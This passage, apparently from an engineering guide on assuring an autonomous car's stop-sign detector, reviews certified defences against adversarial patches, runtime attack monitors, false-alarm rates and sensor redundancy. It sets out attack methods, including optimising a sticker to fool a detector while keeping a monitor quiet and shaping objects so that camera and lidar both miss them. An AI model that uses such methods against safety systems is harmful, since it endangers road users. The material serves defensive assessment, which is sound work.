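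$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\delta}{s}\right)$$

In the example, a change of size 1 can reduce the winner's share from 99% to 63%, which is still a majority. A change of 1.16 can reduce it to 50%, where the guarantee ends. The proof assumes nothing about how f works, so it applies to networks of any size. The radius is the largest that anyone can prove from pA and pB alone.

Nobody can calculate pA exactly for a large network, so the program estimates it from a sample of noisy copies. The estimate follows the same rule as a test campaign without failures. If f gives all 300 copies in a sample the same label, pA is at least 0.99 with 95% confidence. Certifying one camera frame at this level therefore takes about 300 runs of the model, and the certificate has a small chance of being wrong.

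The noise also makes images harder to recognise. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues report:

| Certified radius | Noise level s | Images certified at this radius | Accuracy on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 0.5 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 1.0 | 12% | 44% |

A sticker on the stop sign that covers 2% of a 224 by 224 pixel colour image affects about 1,000 pixels, or 3,010 colour values. If it changes each value by 0.5, the image moves a Euclidean distance of 0.5 × √3,010, or about 27. That is more than 20 times the certified radius of 1.16, so the certificate does not cover the sticker. At 0.5 per value, a radius of 1.16 covers changes to only five values, which is less than two pixels.

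Adding more noise doesn't solve the problem. Reaching a radius of 27 with the same pA and pB would require an s of about 12, twelve times the whole brightness range, and no sign would be recognisable in that much noise. Randomized smoothing suits faint changes spread over the whole image, such as those an attacker could make after breaking into the camera's data path.

### Covering the sticker wherever it is

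A sticker changes a small area of an image a great deal and leaves the rest unchanged. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) uses this to prove a different kind of guarantee. It blanks out parts of the image so that at least one of the blanked versions contains none of the patch, whatever the attacker prints on it. The defence works with any image classifier.

The developer first chooses the largest patch to defend against. Suppose it is 32 by 32 pixels, or 2% of a 224 by 224 image. If the mask moves across the image in steps of 33 pixels, it must be 32 + 33 − 1 = 64 pixels wide for every possible patch to fit completely inside at least one mask. Six positions across and six down give 36 masks.

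At the time of use, the program masks the image in two rounds:

1. It applies each of the 36 masks separately and classifies the 36 results. If all the labels agree, it returns that label.
2. If they disagree, it examines each mask that produced a minority label. It keeps that mask in place, adds each of the 36 masks in turn as a second mask, and classifies the results. If all of them agree with the minority label, it returns that label.
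3. If no minority label passes, it returns the majority label from the first round.

The guarantee holds for an image if the classifier labels the unaltered image correctly under every pair of masks. With 36 masks, there are 666 pairs to check, including those in which both masks are in the same place.

The first-round labels can't all agree on a wrong answer, because one mask covers the patch and gives the right label. A wrong minority label can't pass the second round, because one of the second masks covers the patch and gives the right label instead. If the majority label is wrong, the right label is in the minority. The mask that covers the patch gives the right label with every second mask, so the program returns that label before falling back on the majority. So no patch within the size limit can make the program return a wrong label, even if the attacker knows the model and the defence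 completely.

With a vision transformer, a common type of image classifier, the defence got 83.9% of unaltered ImageNet images right, compared with 84.8% for the undefended model. The share of images with a guarantee depends on the size of the patch:

| Square patch | Share of the image | Images certified |
|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 pixels | 2% | 62.1% |
| 64 × 64 pixels | 8% | 46.1% |
| 112 × 112 pixels | 25% | 20.5% |

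An earlier defence, derandomized smoothing, certified only 14.0% of images against the 2% patch, with 44.4% accuracy on unaltered images.

PatchCleanser took 672 milliseconds per image in its most accurate setting. At 50 km/h a car covers more than 9 metres in that time. The stop-sign detector has 3.9 seconds to find the sign, in which PatchCleanser could process only five frames one after another. A faster setting with fewer masks took 79 milliseconds but certified only 44.3% of images against the same patch. Xiang and colleagues suggest running the masked images in parallel on several processors or defending only some of the frames.

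The threat model for the stop sign allows stickers on up to a fifth of its face. If the software crops the image so that the sign fills 224 by 224 pixels, a single square sticker covering a fifth of it is about 100 pixels wide. On ImageNet, the share of images certified against a patch this size would be between 21% and 46%. The share may be higher for traffic signs, because there are fewer classes to confuse. On ImageNette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, PatchCleanser certified 96.4% of images against a patch covering 2% of the image. The developer would have to measure the certified share on sign images, using the sticker size in the threat model.

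### Newer patch certificates

*PatchCURE* (2023) can reduce the computation needed for patch certificates by applying double masking to the network's intermediate results instead of the image. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends certified patch defences to images with several labels and certifies precision and recall. Such images are closer to road scenes, but the labels don't give each object's location.

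*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) claims a large improvement with only one round of masking. It reports 75.5% certified accuracy on ImageNet against a patch covering 2% of the image, and 84.5% accuracy on unaltered images. The masks overlap so that six of them cover each possible patch. If the labels for the masked images disagree and one label appears exactly six times, the program returns that label. Otherwise, it returns the majority label.

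The paper's four theorems prove how many masks cover the patch, but not that the vote then gives the right answer. An attacker may be able to exploit the voting rule. Suppose the six images whose masks cover the patch are classified as "stop", and the patch makes all but one of the others come out as "speed limit". If the remaining image also comes out as "stop", that label has seven votes. No label then has exactly six, so the program returns the majority label, "speed limit". An assessor should treat the 75.5% as an unproved claim unless a further condition rules out such cases.

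One round of masking isn't necessarily faster, either. With the 48-pixel masks that Lyu and colleagues use against a 32-pixel patch, their formula requires 42 × 28 = 1,176 masks for every image. PatchCleanser stops after 36 runs of the model if all the first-round predictions agree, and needs 1,296 in the worst case. Lyu and colleagues report no running times.

PatchCleanser's certification needs an unaltered image and its correct label, but someone may already have altered the sign in front of a vehicle. A developer might try to run the same check on the road, using the model's output in place of the correct label. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a model was certified on the unaltered image and a patch has changed its output, this check can never certify the patched image. One mask covers the patch and restores the original label, so the outputs disagree. The paper's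 method varies the number of masks and can certify some images that already contain a patch. It did so for 35.1% of ImageNet images with a 16-pixel patch, which covers 0.5% of the image. It may have to combine four masks at once, and there are 58,905 ways to choose four masks from 36.

A defence can guarantee more if it only has to warn of a patch. In tests by Xiang and colleagues, one such method, Minority Reports, certified up to 74.3% of ImageNet images against the 2% patch, but at that setting it lost some accuracy on unaltered images. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) tests certified warnings on images including German traffic signs, and reports that its method stopped more than 80% of actual patch attacks at every patch size tested. However, an attacker can trigger warnings on purpose, so the vehicle needs a safe way to respond to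 them.

### Certificates for detectors

Most of these certificates apply to classifiers. A detector's certificate has to cover each object separately, because a sticker might hide one sign while the detector still finds everything else. *ObjectSeeker* (2022) describes a certified defence against hiding attacks. The defence runs an ordinary detector on many masked versions of the image, including some that remove the whole patch, so the detector can find the attacked object from its visible parts. It then collects the boxes from all the versions and removes duplicates. A separate procedure identifies objects in a labelled image that no patch within the threat model can hide.

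This design favours SR1, the requirement to detect real signs, over SR2, the requirement not to report false ones. The program accepts an object even if the detector finds it in only some of the masked versions, so a false box also has many chances to be accepted. An attacker who wants the car to brake for no reason may find this detector easier to fool than an ordinary one, and a certificate against hiding attacks doesn't cover that risk.

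Zheng and colleagues included ObjectSeeker and another certified defence, DetectorGuard, in their comparison. Against one patch on each image, optimised by a single attack method, they measured these scores for average precision:

| Defence | YOLO v3 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2 | 43.7 |
| DetectorGuard (certified) | 68.5 | 70.6 |
| ObjectSeeker (certified) | 69.2 | 71.5 |
| NutNet (no proof) | 87.4 | 86.1 |

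The scores measure performance under one attack, not certified accuracy, which counts only the objects that no permitted patch can hide. A better attack could therefore lower the score of every defence in the table, but ObjectSeeker and DetectorGuard couldn't fall below their certified accuracy, a guarantee that NutNet lacks. The comparison doesn't report certified accuracy or running times for the two certified defences, and a developer would need both before choosing one for a car. Zheng and colleagues also warn that ObjectSeeker's computation grows exponentially with the number of patches.

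### Verifying the network itself

Formal verification analyses the network's calculations instead of adding noise or masks. The verifier starts with a range for every pixel value and works out the range of every later value, layer by layer. For example, suppose a unit outputs 2a − b, or zero if that is negative. If a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3, the output lies between 0.5 and 1.1. If the lowest possible final score for "stop" exceeds the highest possible score for every other label, no change within the starting ranges can alter the answer.

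This method is conservative because the ranges don't capture how values depend on each other. If two units have outputs between 0.5 and 1.1 that are always equal, their difference is always zero, but the ranges alone allow any difference from −0.6 to 0.6. These overestimates accumulate over many layers, so the verifier may fail to certify an image even when no attack could change the model's output.

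Exact verifiers avoid this by checking two cases for each undecided unit, one where it outputs zero and one where it outputs a positive number. With 50 undecided units there can be about 10¹⁵ combinations, although good programs rule out many of them at once. In 2019, according to Cohen and colleagues, exact methods could handle networks of up to about 100,000 units, and only if training had kept the network easy to verify. Conservative methods could handle larger networks, but nobody had made them work on classifiers for full-size ImageNet images. Verifiers have improved since, so a developer should try a current one on the actual detector before ruling out verification.

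Patches are especially hard for this approach because the pixels inside them can take any value. Xiang and colleagues compare PatchCleanser with an early defence that trains a network so that range calculations can certify it. The early defence certified 51.9% of CIFAR-10 images against a patch covering 0.4% of the image, while PatchCleanser certified 94.3%. The early defence needed too much computation to run on ImageNet. Work on the problem continues, for example in *Robustness Verification against Patch Attacks via Group-Lasso Semidefinite Relaxation* (2026).

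Verification is more practical when a few numbers can describe the change to the image, such as the thickness of fog or haze. Hawkins's use case for the road-sign detector applies verification to both fog and haze.

### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate covers only the set of changes it was computed for. If the developer prepares PatchCleanser for a 32-pixel patch and the attacker uses a 40-pixel one, the patch can extend beyond every mask, and the proof no longer applies. Overestimating the patch size is safer but reduces the number of certified images. Allowing more shapes also reduces it. In a test on 500 ImageNet images, the certified share fell from 68.2% to 49.8% when the patch could be any rectangle covering 1% of the image instead of only a square.

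Most patch certificates cover only one patch, but the usual example of an attacked stop sign has several stickers. PatchCleanser can handle two patches by treating every pair of masks as one mask. On the same 500 images, it certified 45.8% against two 1% patches, compared with 63.2% against one 2% patch. A developer could instead treat the stickers as one large patch that encloses them all. But if one sticker is near the top of the sign and another near the bottom, the mask would hide most of the sign and leave too little for any classifier to recognise.

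Some certificates guarantee only that the label stays the same. If a smoothed classifier labels 99% of the noisy copies of a stop sign as a speed limit sign, it gets the same certified radius, 1.16, as one that labels 99% of them correctly. An assessor should therefore ask for certified accuracy, which counts an image only if its label is correct and guaranteed not to change.

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that are proved to be classified correctly under any attack the certificate covers. A figure of 62% doesn't mean that an attack on a given sign has a 38% chance of success. Some of the uncertified images may withstand every attack even though the proof fails for them, while others may be misclassified every time they are attacked. An attacker can look for a junction where the sign is small, faded or partly behind a branch, so that even one mask hides the detail needed to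 classify it. Certified accuracy is also measured on single images, and the conditions that prevent a certificate in one frame will often persist for much of the vehicle's approach.

Image processing elsewhere in the vehicle can break a certificate's assumptions before the image reaches the detector. A patch certificate assumes that the sticker changes only the pixels it covers. In Hawkins's example, however, the software evens out the light in each frame before detection. A very bright or dark sticker could change how the software adjusts the whole frame, altering pixels far from the sticker. Masks applied afterwards would remove the sticker but not these other changes. The developer has to apply the masks before any such step, or show that the step keeps the change inside the patch.

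A certificate also does not cover what happens after detection. The object database may discard a correct detection, or the extra computing time may delay it until it is too late for the car to stop.

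## Can a monitor notice an attack while the system runs?

Some attacks still work after hardening, and certificates cover only some kinds of image change. A developer can therefore add a runtime monitor, a component that checks inputs or outputs during operation and can trigger a safe response. The monitor must raise an alarm when the detector's answer should be trusted less, early enough for the vehicle to react, but it doesn't have to read the sign correctly itself.

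Every monitor compares the output of the camera or the detector with an expectation, which may come from the training images, the model's usual confidence, earlier frames or knowledge of the road. If the output still matches that expectation during an attack, the monitor will not raise an alarm, even if the detector makes a serious error.

### Unusual images and unusual conditions

Out-of-distribution detection looks for inputs that are unlike the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025), a review from the University of York, gives the example of a car developed for Europe encountering a Chinese traffic sign. The monitor scores each image, for example by its closeness to the training images, and raises an alarm if the score falls below a threshold.

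Such a monitor could notice a large, garish patch that hides or imitates a sign. It has more trouble with changes that leave the image looking ordinary. In *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors*, Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) tested 16 monitors that a developer can add to a finished classifier. The attacks targeted only the classifier, yet they rated just two of the 16 monitors as even partly robust. Most of these monitors come from work on unfamiliar objects and scenes, but an altered picture of a stop sign still shows a stop sign.

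The York review deals mainly with accidental causes, such as faulty sensors and changes in weather, and mentions attacks only in passing. It also warns that an unusual input isn't necessarily unsafe. A stop sign with a football club's sticker on it is unusual, but the detector may still recognise it correctly.

Some monitors check the driving conditions instead of the image's content. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, use human-readable rules to link conditions to the detector's past errors. In one of their examples, the detector is reliable on a clear day on a city street with a stated image contrast. On their driving data, the monitor improved safety more than competing monitors while keeping the driving function available. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance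 Using Causal Risk Analysis*, combine measurements of fog, rain, light and speed into a running estimate of how far to trust a self-parking car's object detector.

Both designs monitor environmental conditions rather than attacks. Putting stickers on a sign on a clear day would change none of these measurements, so the monitor would still report good conditions.

GuardAI, an EU-funded project on AI in safety-critical devices, has tried a simpler comparison. Its *Report on adversarial, context-aware and anomaly detection techniques* (Pikoulis, Mavrokefalidis and Lalos, 2026) describes a method that reduces an image to a 64-bit fingerprint and counts the bits that differ from a reference image's fingerprint. One version shrinks the image to an 8 by 8 grid and records which cells are brighter than average. The project's test images contained noise, blur and simulated rain, fog and snow, but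 no optimised stickers. On a frame of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, each cell would cover 240 by 135 pixels, so a sticker on a distant sign might not change a single bit. The method also needs a clean image of the same scene, which a moving car rarely has.

### The model's own uncertainty

A monitor could look for hiding attacks by checking the low-scoring boxes that the vehicle normally discards. A hiding attack may leave the boxes on a sign just below the reporting threshold, so a run of such boxes in one place could reveal the sign. The attacker can respond by pushing the scores further down. The monitor would miss an appearing attack that produces a confident false detection, because that detection scores above the threshold.

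GuardAI's researchers have developed C-EDL, a more elaborate method for classifiers. It makes several copies of an image, changes each in a way that should not affect the label, and runs the classifier on all of them. If the results conflict, the method keeps the predicted label but reports more uncertainty, and the system can then decline to use the label.

Pikoulis and colleagues measure the share of attacked images that the system still accepts. Under strong PGD attacks, this share exceeded 60 to 70% for the standard method but stayed below 20% for C-EDL. GuardAI (2026) advertises a best-case reduction of 90%. The attacks were deliberate, but the images were handwritten digits, with pictures of clothing as the unfamiliar inputs. This task is very different from detecting a small sign in a street.

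### From signal to alarm

GuardAI has also compared two models that process the same image. One is an object detector, and the other is a segmentation model, which labels every pixel. Applied to the stop-sign detector, the method would work like this:

1. The detector draws its boxes, and the segmentation model labels the pixels.
2. For each box, the monitor finds the most common pixel label inside it.
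3. The box is consistent if that label matches the detector's class.
4. The monitor combines the results into a score for the whole image, for example the share of boxes that are consistent.
5. It raises an alarm if the score is below a threshold. The developer could set this threshold so that 99.9% of unaltered images pass.

Suppose an appearing attack makes the detector report a stop sign on a van, while the segmentation model labels the same pixels "vehicle". If the other nine boxes are consistent, the score is 0.9. The threshold must then be above 0.9 to raise an alarm, but a single ordinary mistake among ten boxes would also raise one. For this use, checking each stop sign separately would work better than averaging over the image.

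Hiding attacks are a bigger problem for this method because it starts from the detector's boxes. If the detector draws no box around a sign, the method doesn't check that sign, and the score can remain perfect. The developer could add a reverse check for pixels labelled as a sign where the detector has drawn no box. That check fails if the same sticker fools both models, which is more likely if they share their early layers.

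Pikoulis and colleagues tested the method against one-step and repeated attacks that alter pixels. They report that agreement between the two models often dropped significantly even when the detector's accuracy stayed fairly high, but they give no detection or false-alarm rates. Each attack was optimised to fool only one of the two models. They say the most critical remaining work is to test the method against an attacker who preserves the agreement.

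### Agreement over time and with physics

A real stop sign stays where it is and grows steadily in the image as the car approaches. A monitor can use this to check the sign's size. Suppose its width in the image increases from w₁ to w₂ pixels while the car drives s metres towards it. For a stationary object straight ahead, the original distance D and the real width W are

$$D = \frac{s\,w_2}{w_2-w_1}, \qquad W = \frac{w_1 D}{F}$$

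where F is the camera's focal length in pixels. Take F = 1,000 and a supposed stop sign that grows from 15 to 20 pixels over 5 metres. It was 20 metres away and is only 30 centimetres wide, whereas a typical US stop sign is about 75 centimetres wide. It could be a picture on a T-shirt.

The same check can detect a picture of a sign on a moving van, because the picture's size would not change as a roadside sign's should. It would not detect a full-size picture on a fixed board. The check also needs time, because a real sign 60 metres away grows by only about one pixel as the car travels the next 5 metres, which is within the detector's normal error.

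Monitoring detections over time can reveal a hiding attack that only partly works. If the detector reports a sign at 70 metres and loses it at 60 with nothing in the way, the monitor can raise an alarm. If the sign is in plain view but first detected at 10 metres, the monitor can still flag a fault, but too late for the car to stop. If the attack hides the sign throughout the approach, the monitor has no detections to compare and cannot notice the attack this way.

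*AD²* (2026) describes a monitor trained to detect attacks on driving systems. It takes images from left, centre and right cameras at two successive moments and learns how they normally agree. This could reveal tampering with one camera's data, or a disturbance that changes from frame to frame. A sticker on a real sign appears in every camera that can see the sign and stays the same between frames, so this comparison seems much less likely to detect it.

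### Agreement with context

To notice a sign that stays hidden throughout the approach, a monitor needs other evidence that the sign should be there, such as a stop junction on a map or a stop line on the road. The same information helps against appearing attacks, because a stop sign on an open stretch of motorway is probably false. The GuardAI project plans to use location, maps, several sensors and other vehicles or robots as context against attacks, according to KIOS, a participating research centre at the University of Cyprus. Comparing different sensors raises the question of whether one attack can fool them all.

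Detections can conflict with context even without an attack, because road workers put up temporary stop signs and maps go out of date. The York review describes a monitor that checks the perceived scene against logical rules, but notes that such rules can be too inflexible. An attacker can also choose a place where the false answer looks plausible, such as a minor junction that might have a stop sign.

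### Why most alarms are false

Even a very accurate monitor would mostly raise false alarms if attacks are rare. Let q be the share of signs that someone has attacked, t the share of attacked signs that trigger an alarm, and f the share of other signs that do. The probability that an alarm is due to an attack is

$$P(\text{attack} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{t\,q}{t\,q + f\,(1-q)}$$

Suppose one sign in a million is attacked, and the monitor catches 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of other signs. The probability that an alarm is a real attack is then 0.00000099/(0.00000099 + 0.001), or about one in a thousand.

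If 10,000 cars each passed 20 stop signs a day, their monitors would together raise about 200 false alarms a day and one correct alarm every five days. Catching every attack instead of 99% would barely change that ratio. For half the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall a thousandfold, to about one sign in a million.

Published results rarely show whether a monitor comes close to such rates. Researchers often report the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the monitor gives a randomly chosen attacked image a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. GUIDE, another uncertainty method from GuardAI, typically achieves an area above 90% on attacked digits. Even 95% can be far too low for a car. If the suspicion scores of clean and attacked images follow normal curves with the same spread, a monitor with an area of 95% catches only about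 22% of attacks when its false-alarm rate is 0.1%. Hodge and colleagues recommend stating the requirement as a false-positive rate at a given true-positive rate, which avoids this problem.

The false-alarm rate also depends on whether it is counted per frame, per approach to a sign or per kilometre. A rate of 0.1% per frame gives a 16% chance of at least one false alarm over the 170 frames of an approach, if the frames are independent. Requiring several suspicious frames in a row before raising an alarm reduces that chance, but a faded sign can look suspicious in every frame. A monitor for hidden signs also has to check roads with no sign, because the locations of hidden signs aren't known in advance. If it raises one false alarm per thousand 80-metre stretches of road, that is one every 80 kilometres.

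Repeated alarms can be more informative than a single one. If the monitor's errors were independent, a second alarm at the same sign would raise the probability of an attack to about 50%, and a third to 99.9%. In practice, the same dirt or unusual background may fool the monitor each time, so someone still has to look at the images.

An alarm may still be useful when there is no attack. If snow covers a sign, the detector may well miss it, and the vehicle should drive cautiously. A developer should therefore count separately the alarms that come from attacks, from ordinary detector errors and from signs that the detector reads correctly.

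### What should the vehicle do?

Because most alarms are false, the response must be affordable when nothing is wrong. If C is the harm done by responding to a false alarm and H is the harm prevented by responding to a real attack, defence against attacks justifies the response only if

$$\frac{C}{H} < \frac{t\,q}{f\,(1-q)}$$

In the example, the right-hand side is about 1/1,000. Four responses compare as follows:

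| Response | Cost of a false alarm | Benefit during an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Log the images | Storage and time to review them | None for this car, but later cars may benefit |
| Slow down | A few seconds' delay | More time to find the sign, and a shorter stopping distance |
| Hand over to a person | An interruption, and less trust in later alarms | The person may read the sign correctly |
| Minimal-risk stop | A blocked lane or a rear-end collision | The car does not enter the junction |

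Driving 80 metres at 30 km/h instead of 50 takes only about four seconds longer and, under the earlier braking assumptions, cuts the stopping distance from 26 metres to 11. If the car slows early enough, the stickers have to keep hiding the sign for another 15 metres, and some of the stickers described earlier worked much worse at close range. If the system suspects that a sign is false, slowing gently while it checks the map is safer than braking hard at once.

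Handing control to the driver relies on a person's ability to read the altered sign. *Mitigation of Camouflaged Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) notes that human drivers can often detect such attacks. But the driver has at most 3.9 seconds to respond while the car can still stop in time, and someone who was reading a message may need all of that to understand the situation. A thousand false alarms for each real attack would also teach drivers to ignore the alarm. Hodge and colleagues warn that false alarms create distrust among operators. Handover works better in medical imaging, where a radiologist can usually examine a flagged scan without having to decide within seconds.

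In a minimal-risk stop, the vehicle stops in the safest place it can reach, such as the hard shoulder. Suppose one in 100 of these stops causes a crash. With a thousand false alarms for each real attack, the stops would cause about ten crashes for every one they might prevent. A full stop therefore makes more sense when the camera is blocked or the alarm persists after the car has slowed. Aircraft need a different response because they can't simply stop in the air.

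An attacker may also want the vehicle to stop, for example to block a road or trap a passenger. If the vehicle stops whenever the monitor detects a strange-looking picture, he can cause a stop without imitating a stop sign, which may take no expertise. The threat model should therefore include attacks that deliberately set off the alarm, and the test team should measure how easily they cause each response.

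Pikoulis and colleagues propose graded responses for future versions of GuardAI's image check. Depending on how suspicious an image is, the system could take another image, consult a different sensor or reduce the vehicle's autonomy. For the stop-sign detector, a sensible sequence would be to log every alarm, slow the vehicle if a junction may be near, and stop it only if the doubt remains. The monitor has to run quickly enough to allow these responses. Hodge and colleagues found that very few papers report running times and even fewer consider the worst case.

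### When attacks target the monitor too

Claimed detection rates usually come from attacks that ignore the monitor. An attacker who knows about it can search for a change that fools the detector and keeps the alarm quiet:

$$\max_{d \in S}\; \big[L(\theta,\, x+d,\, y) - \lambda\, a(x+d)\big]$$

Here a is the monitor's suspicion score, and λ is the weight the attacker gives to avoiding the alarm. This is the same kind of search as before, with one extra term. For example, to defeat GuardAI's comparison of two models, the attacker would look for a sticker that makes both models give the same wrong answer.

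Detection rates have tended to fall sharply under such attacks. *Better the Devil you Know* (2019) tested out-of-distribution monitors that performed well on unmodified unfamiliar images. When the researchers altered those images to produce confident predictions, detection became much worse, and up to 47.5% of the altered images got past one monitor. Both monitors treated low confidence as the warning sign, so an attacker only had to raise the confidence. The result is old and concerns classifiers, but the adaptive attacks on thirteen later defences, described earlier, give no reason to think the problem has gone away.

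The share of attacks that a monitor misses limits how much risk reduction a plan may claim. If a monitor catches 99% of attacks and the response always works, it reduces the number of successful attacks by a factor of 100. If 47.5% get past it, the factor is about two. Late alarms and failed responses lower the factor further. A monitor that catches 99% of attacks but raises the alarm in time for only half of those prevents at most 49.5% of the resulting failures.

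The developer can claim the risk reduction measured under representative conditions for rain, dirt and unfamiliar scenes. A claim about attacks should rest on tests of whole approaches in which the test team attacked the detector and the monitor together, within the limits of the threat model. Without those tests, the developer should assume in the plan that the monitor does not reduce the risk from an attacker who knows about it. The developer may still install the monitor, because it can catch careless attackers and ordinary failures.

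## Does redundancy help when failures are deliberate?

Redundancy gives a system more than one source for the same information, so that one failure doesn't have to cause an accident. It works best when the sources fail independently, but an attacker can look for an object that makes them fail together. The developer of the stop-sign detector therefore needs to know how often a second source fails when an attacker has fooled the first.

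### Second channels and the rules that combine them

A vehicle can check one camera's detections against those from other cameras, which view a stop sign from different positions, or against other kinds of sensor. Lidar measures distances with laser pulses, which reveals an object's shape. Radar uses radio waves and gives a coarser picture, but it also measures how fast things are moving. The developer can also run two different models on the same image, store the positions of stop signs in a map, or add a simple safety channel that can override the main system.

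Lidar and radar help less with a stop sign than with a parked lorry, because neither can read the word on the sign. Even the sign's shape is hard to make out from a distance. If a lidar's beams are 0.4 degrees apart vertically, they are 42 centimetres apart at 60 metres, so only one or two hit a sign 75 centimetres high.

Sensor fusion combines the channels. Khan and colleagues distinguish early fusion, which merges raw or lightly processed data before detecting objects, from late fusion, which detects objects separately for each sensor and then merges the results. With late fusion, the developer can write down the rule for merging them. The next table assumes that each channel independently misses one real object in 1,000 and reports a false object in one case in 1,000.

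| Rule for accepting an object | Missed objects | False objects | A hiding attack must fool | An appearing attack must fool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two channels reports it | 1 in a million | 1 in 500 | both | either one |
| Both channels report it | 1 in 500 | 1 in a million | either one | both |
| Two of three channels report it | 3 in a million | 3 in a million | two | two |

Accepting a report from either channel makes it easier to meet SR1, the requirement to detect real stop signs, but harder to meet SR2, the requirement not to report false ones. Requiring both channels to agree does the reverse. Voting protects against both kinds of error, but it needs three channels that can each recognise a stop sign, and a camera, a lidar and a radar can't all do that.

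In early fusion, a trained network usually sets how much weight each sensor gets. No one can tell the weighting rule from the design, and the network may protect against neither missed objects nor false detections.

### When both channels fail together

If two channels each miss one object in 1,000 and their failures are independent, both miss the same object once in a million. But real channels share a power supply, a clock, a dirty windscreen or a software library. Suppose 10% of each channel's failures are common-cause failures, which disable both channels at once. These affect one object in 10,000. The other 90% coincide by chance less than once in a million, so both channels miss about one object in 10,000, a hundred times as many as if their failures were independent.

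An attack changes the calculation because the second channel's failure is no longer rare. Suppose an altered object defeats the camera in 90% of attempts and, when it does, also defeats the second channel 30% of the time. Both channels then fail in 27% of attempts (0.9 × 0.3). An engineer who instead used the second channel's ordinary failure rate of 0.1% would get 0.09%, which is 300 times too low.

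The second channel still helps in this example, cutting the attacker's success rate from 90% to 27%. But that is a factor of about three, so the plan can't claim a factor of 1,000. Fleet statistics wouldn't reveal the difference either. If one sign in a million carries the attack, attacks add less than 0.3% to the ordinary rate of double failures, even though more than one in four cars passing an attacked sign would miss it on both channels.

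The 30% has to come from a test, and the test has to use objects that someone designed to fool both channels.

### One shape that camera and lidar both miss

Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, carried out the first such test on a self-driving system that combines camera and lidar data. Stickers change an object's colours but barely affect lidar, so the researchers changed the object's shape, which affects both sensors. They started with a computer model of an ordinary object, such as a traffic cone. A program simulated how the object would look to the camera and where laser pulses would hit it, calculated how moving each point on its surface would affect both detectors, and moved the points to make both miss the object. It repeated this for many positions on the road, much as an attacker optimises a sticker over many views.

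Cao and colleagues attacked detectors from Apollo, Baidu's self-driving software, and Autoware, an open-source system. They combined two lidar models with two camera models and inserted the objects digitally into 100 recorded road scenes. An attack counted as a success only if neither the lidar nor the camera detector reported the object, so no late-fusion rule could have detected it. The attack succeeded in every scene for cones and benches, and in at least 91% of scenes for toy cars. It moved points on the objects' surfaces by less than 3.5 centimetres on average. Random dents of about the same size worked in only 8% of scenes, so the attack succeeded because it searched for effective shapes, not because the surfaces were dented.

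In a driving simulator, Apollo hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and an ordinary cone in none. The physical tests were more limited. The researchers built a miniature road at about one-seventh scale and recorded a printed version of the altered cone with a real lidar and a phone camera. The lidar and camera detectors both missed it at 18 of 20 positions, whereas at least one of them found an ordinary cone at 19. At full size, the researchers tested only the lidar detector, which found an altered cube in 1 of 108 frames and a plain cube in 84 of 99. None of the physical tests used a complete self-driving car.

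Cao and colleagues assume an attacker who knows both models. They suggest adding radar or sensors at other positions, but warn that an object's shape can affect radar too. Khan and colleagues cite later work by Zhu and colleagues in which objects interfered with camera, lidar and radar at once. Adding a third sensor therefore makes a successful attack harder to find but does not rule one out.

All of these objects were obstacles. An attacker who wants to hide a stop sign from both a camera and a lidar would have to bend the sign or attach something to it, which drivers may notice. But if the lidar can't identify stop signs, the attacker only needs to fool the camera.

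### When a network does the fusing

Cao and colleagues tested late fusion with fixed rules but did not test trained fusion networks. In *AdvMTO*, Cui, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested two such networks, DeepInteraction and BEVFusion, along with BEVFormer, which uses only cameras. They inserted an altered traffic cone into recorded drives, fitting a separate version to each detector. They counted an attack as successful if the detector's confidence fell below 0.3 for a cone it would normally detect.

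| Detector | Sensors | Success with altered colours | Success with altered colours and shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepInteraction | Cameras and lidar | 100% | 100% |
| BEVFusion | Cameras and lidar | 23% | 81% |
| BEVFormer | Cameras | 85% | not applicable |

Altering the colours left the lidar data unchanged, so DeepInteraction still had accurate measurements of the cone's shape. Its average confidence nevertheless fell from 0.54 to 0.03, which means the second sensor gave almost no protection. BEVFusion relied more on lidar and mostly withstood the colour change, but the attacker could overcome this by also moving the surface by up to 10 centimetres. When Cui and colleagues adapted an older method by Cao and colleagues, it succeeded 73% of the time against DeepInteraction and 3% against BEVFusion. The newer attack succeeded 81% of the time against BEVFusion, so the 3% reflects the older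 method's limits as well as the detector's strength. All of these results come from digital tests in which the attacker knew the model.

A network can make just as little use of radar. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) disturbed one sensor at a time in five models that combine cameras with radar. In the two models that detect objects, strong blur in the front camera reduced the average precision of both by about 25%, whereas deleting 70% of the radar points reduced it by only about 3%. The loss levelled off near 25% under most kinds of blur, probably because the other cameras kept working. If so, radar did little to replace the blurred camera.

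Zhou and colleagues trace the imbalance to the order in which the software processes the sensor data. The software commonly proposes objects from the camera image first and then keeps only the radar points that match a proposal. If the camera misses a car, the software discards the radar echoes from that car. A hiding attack therefore only has to fool the camera, even though the system also has radar. The tests used blur and lens effects instead of optimised patches, so they measure how much these models depend on the camera but not how often a patch would succeed.

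The dominant sensor differs between designs. *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes an attack that delays one sensor's data so that it no longer matches the other's. Delaying the camera by one frame reduced BEVFusion's precision on cars by 7.4%, and longer camera delays reduced it only slightly further. Delaying the lidar was much more damaging. A developer can find the dominant sensor by corrupting each one in turn. If the system stops detecting stop signs when only the camera fails, the developer can't count the other sensors as a second channel for that task in the safety case.

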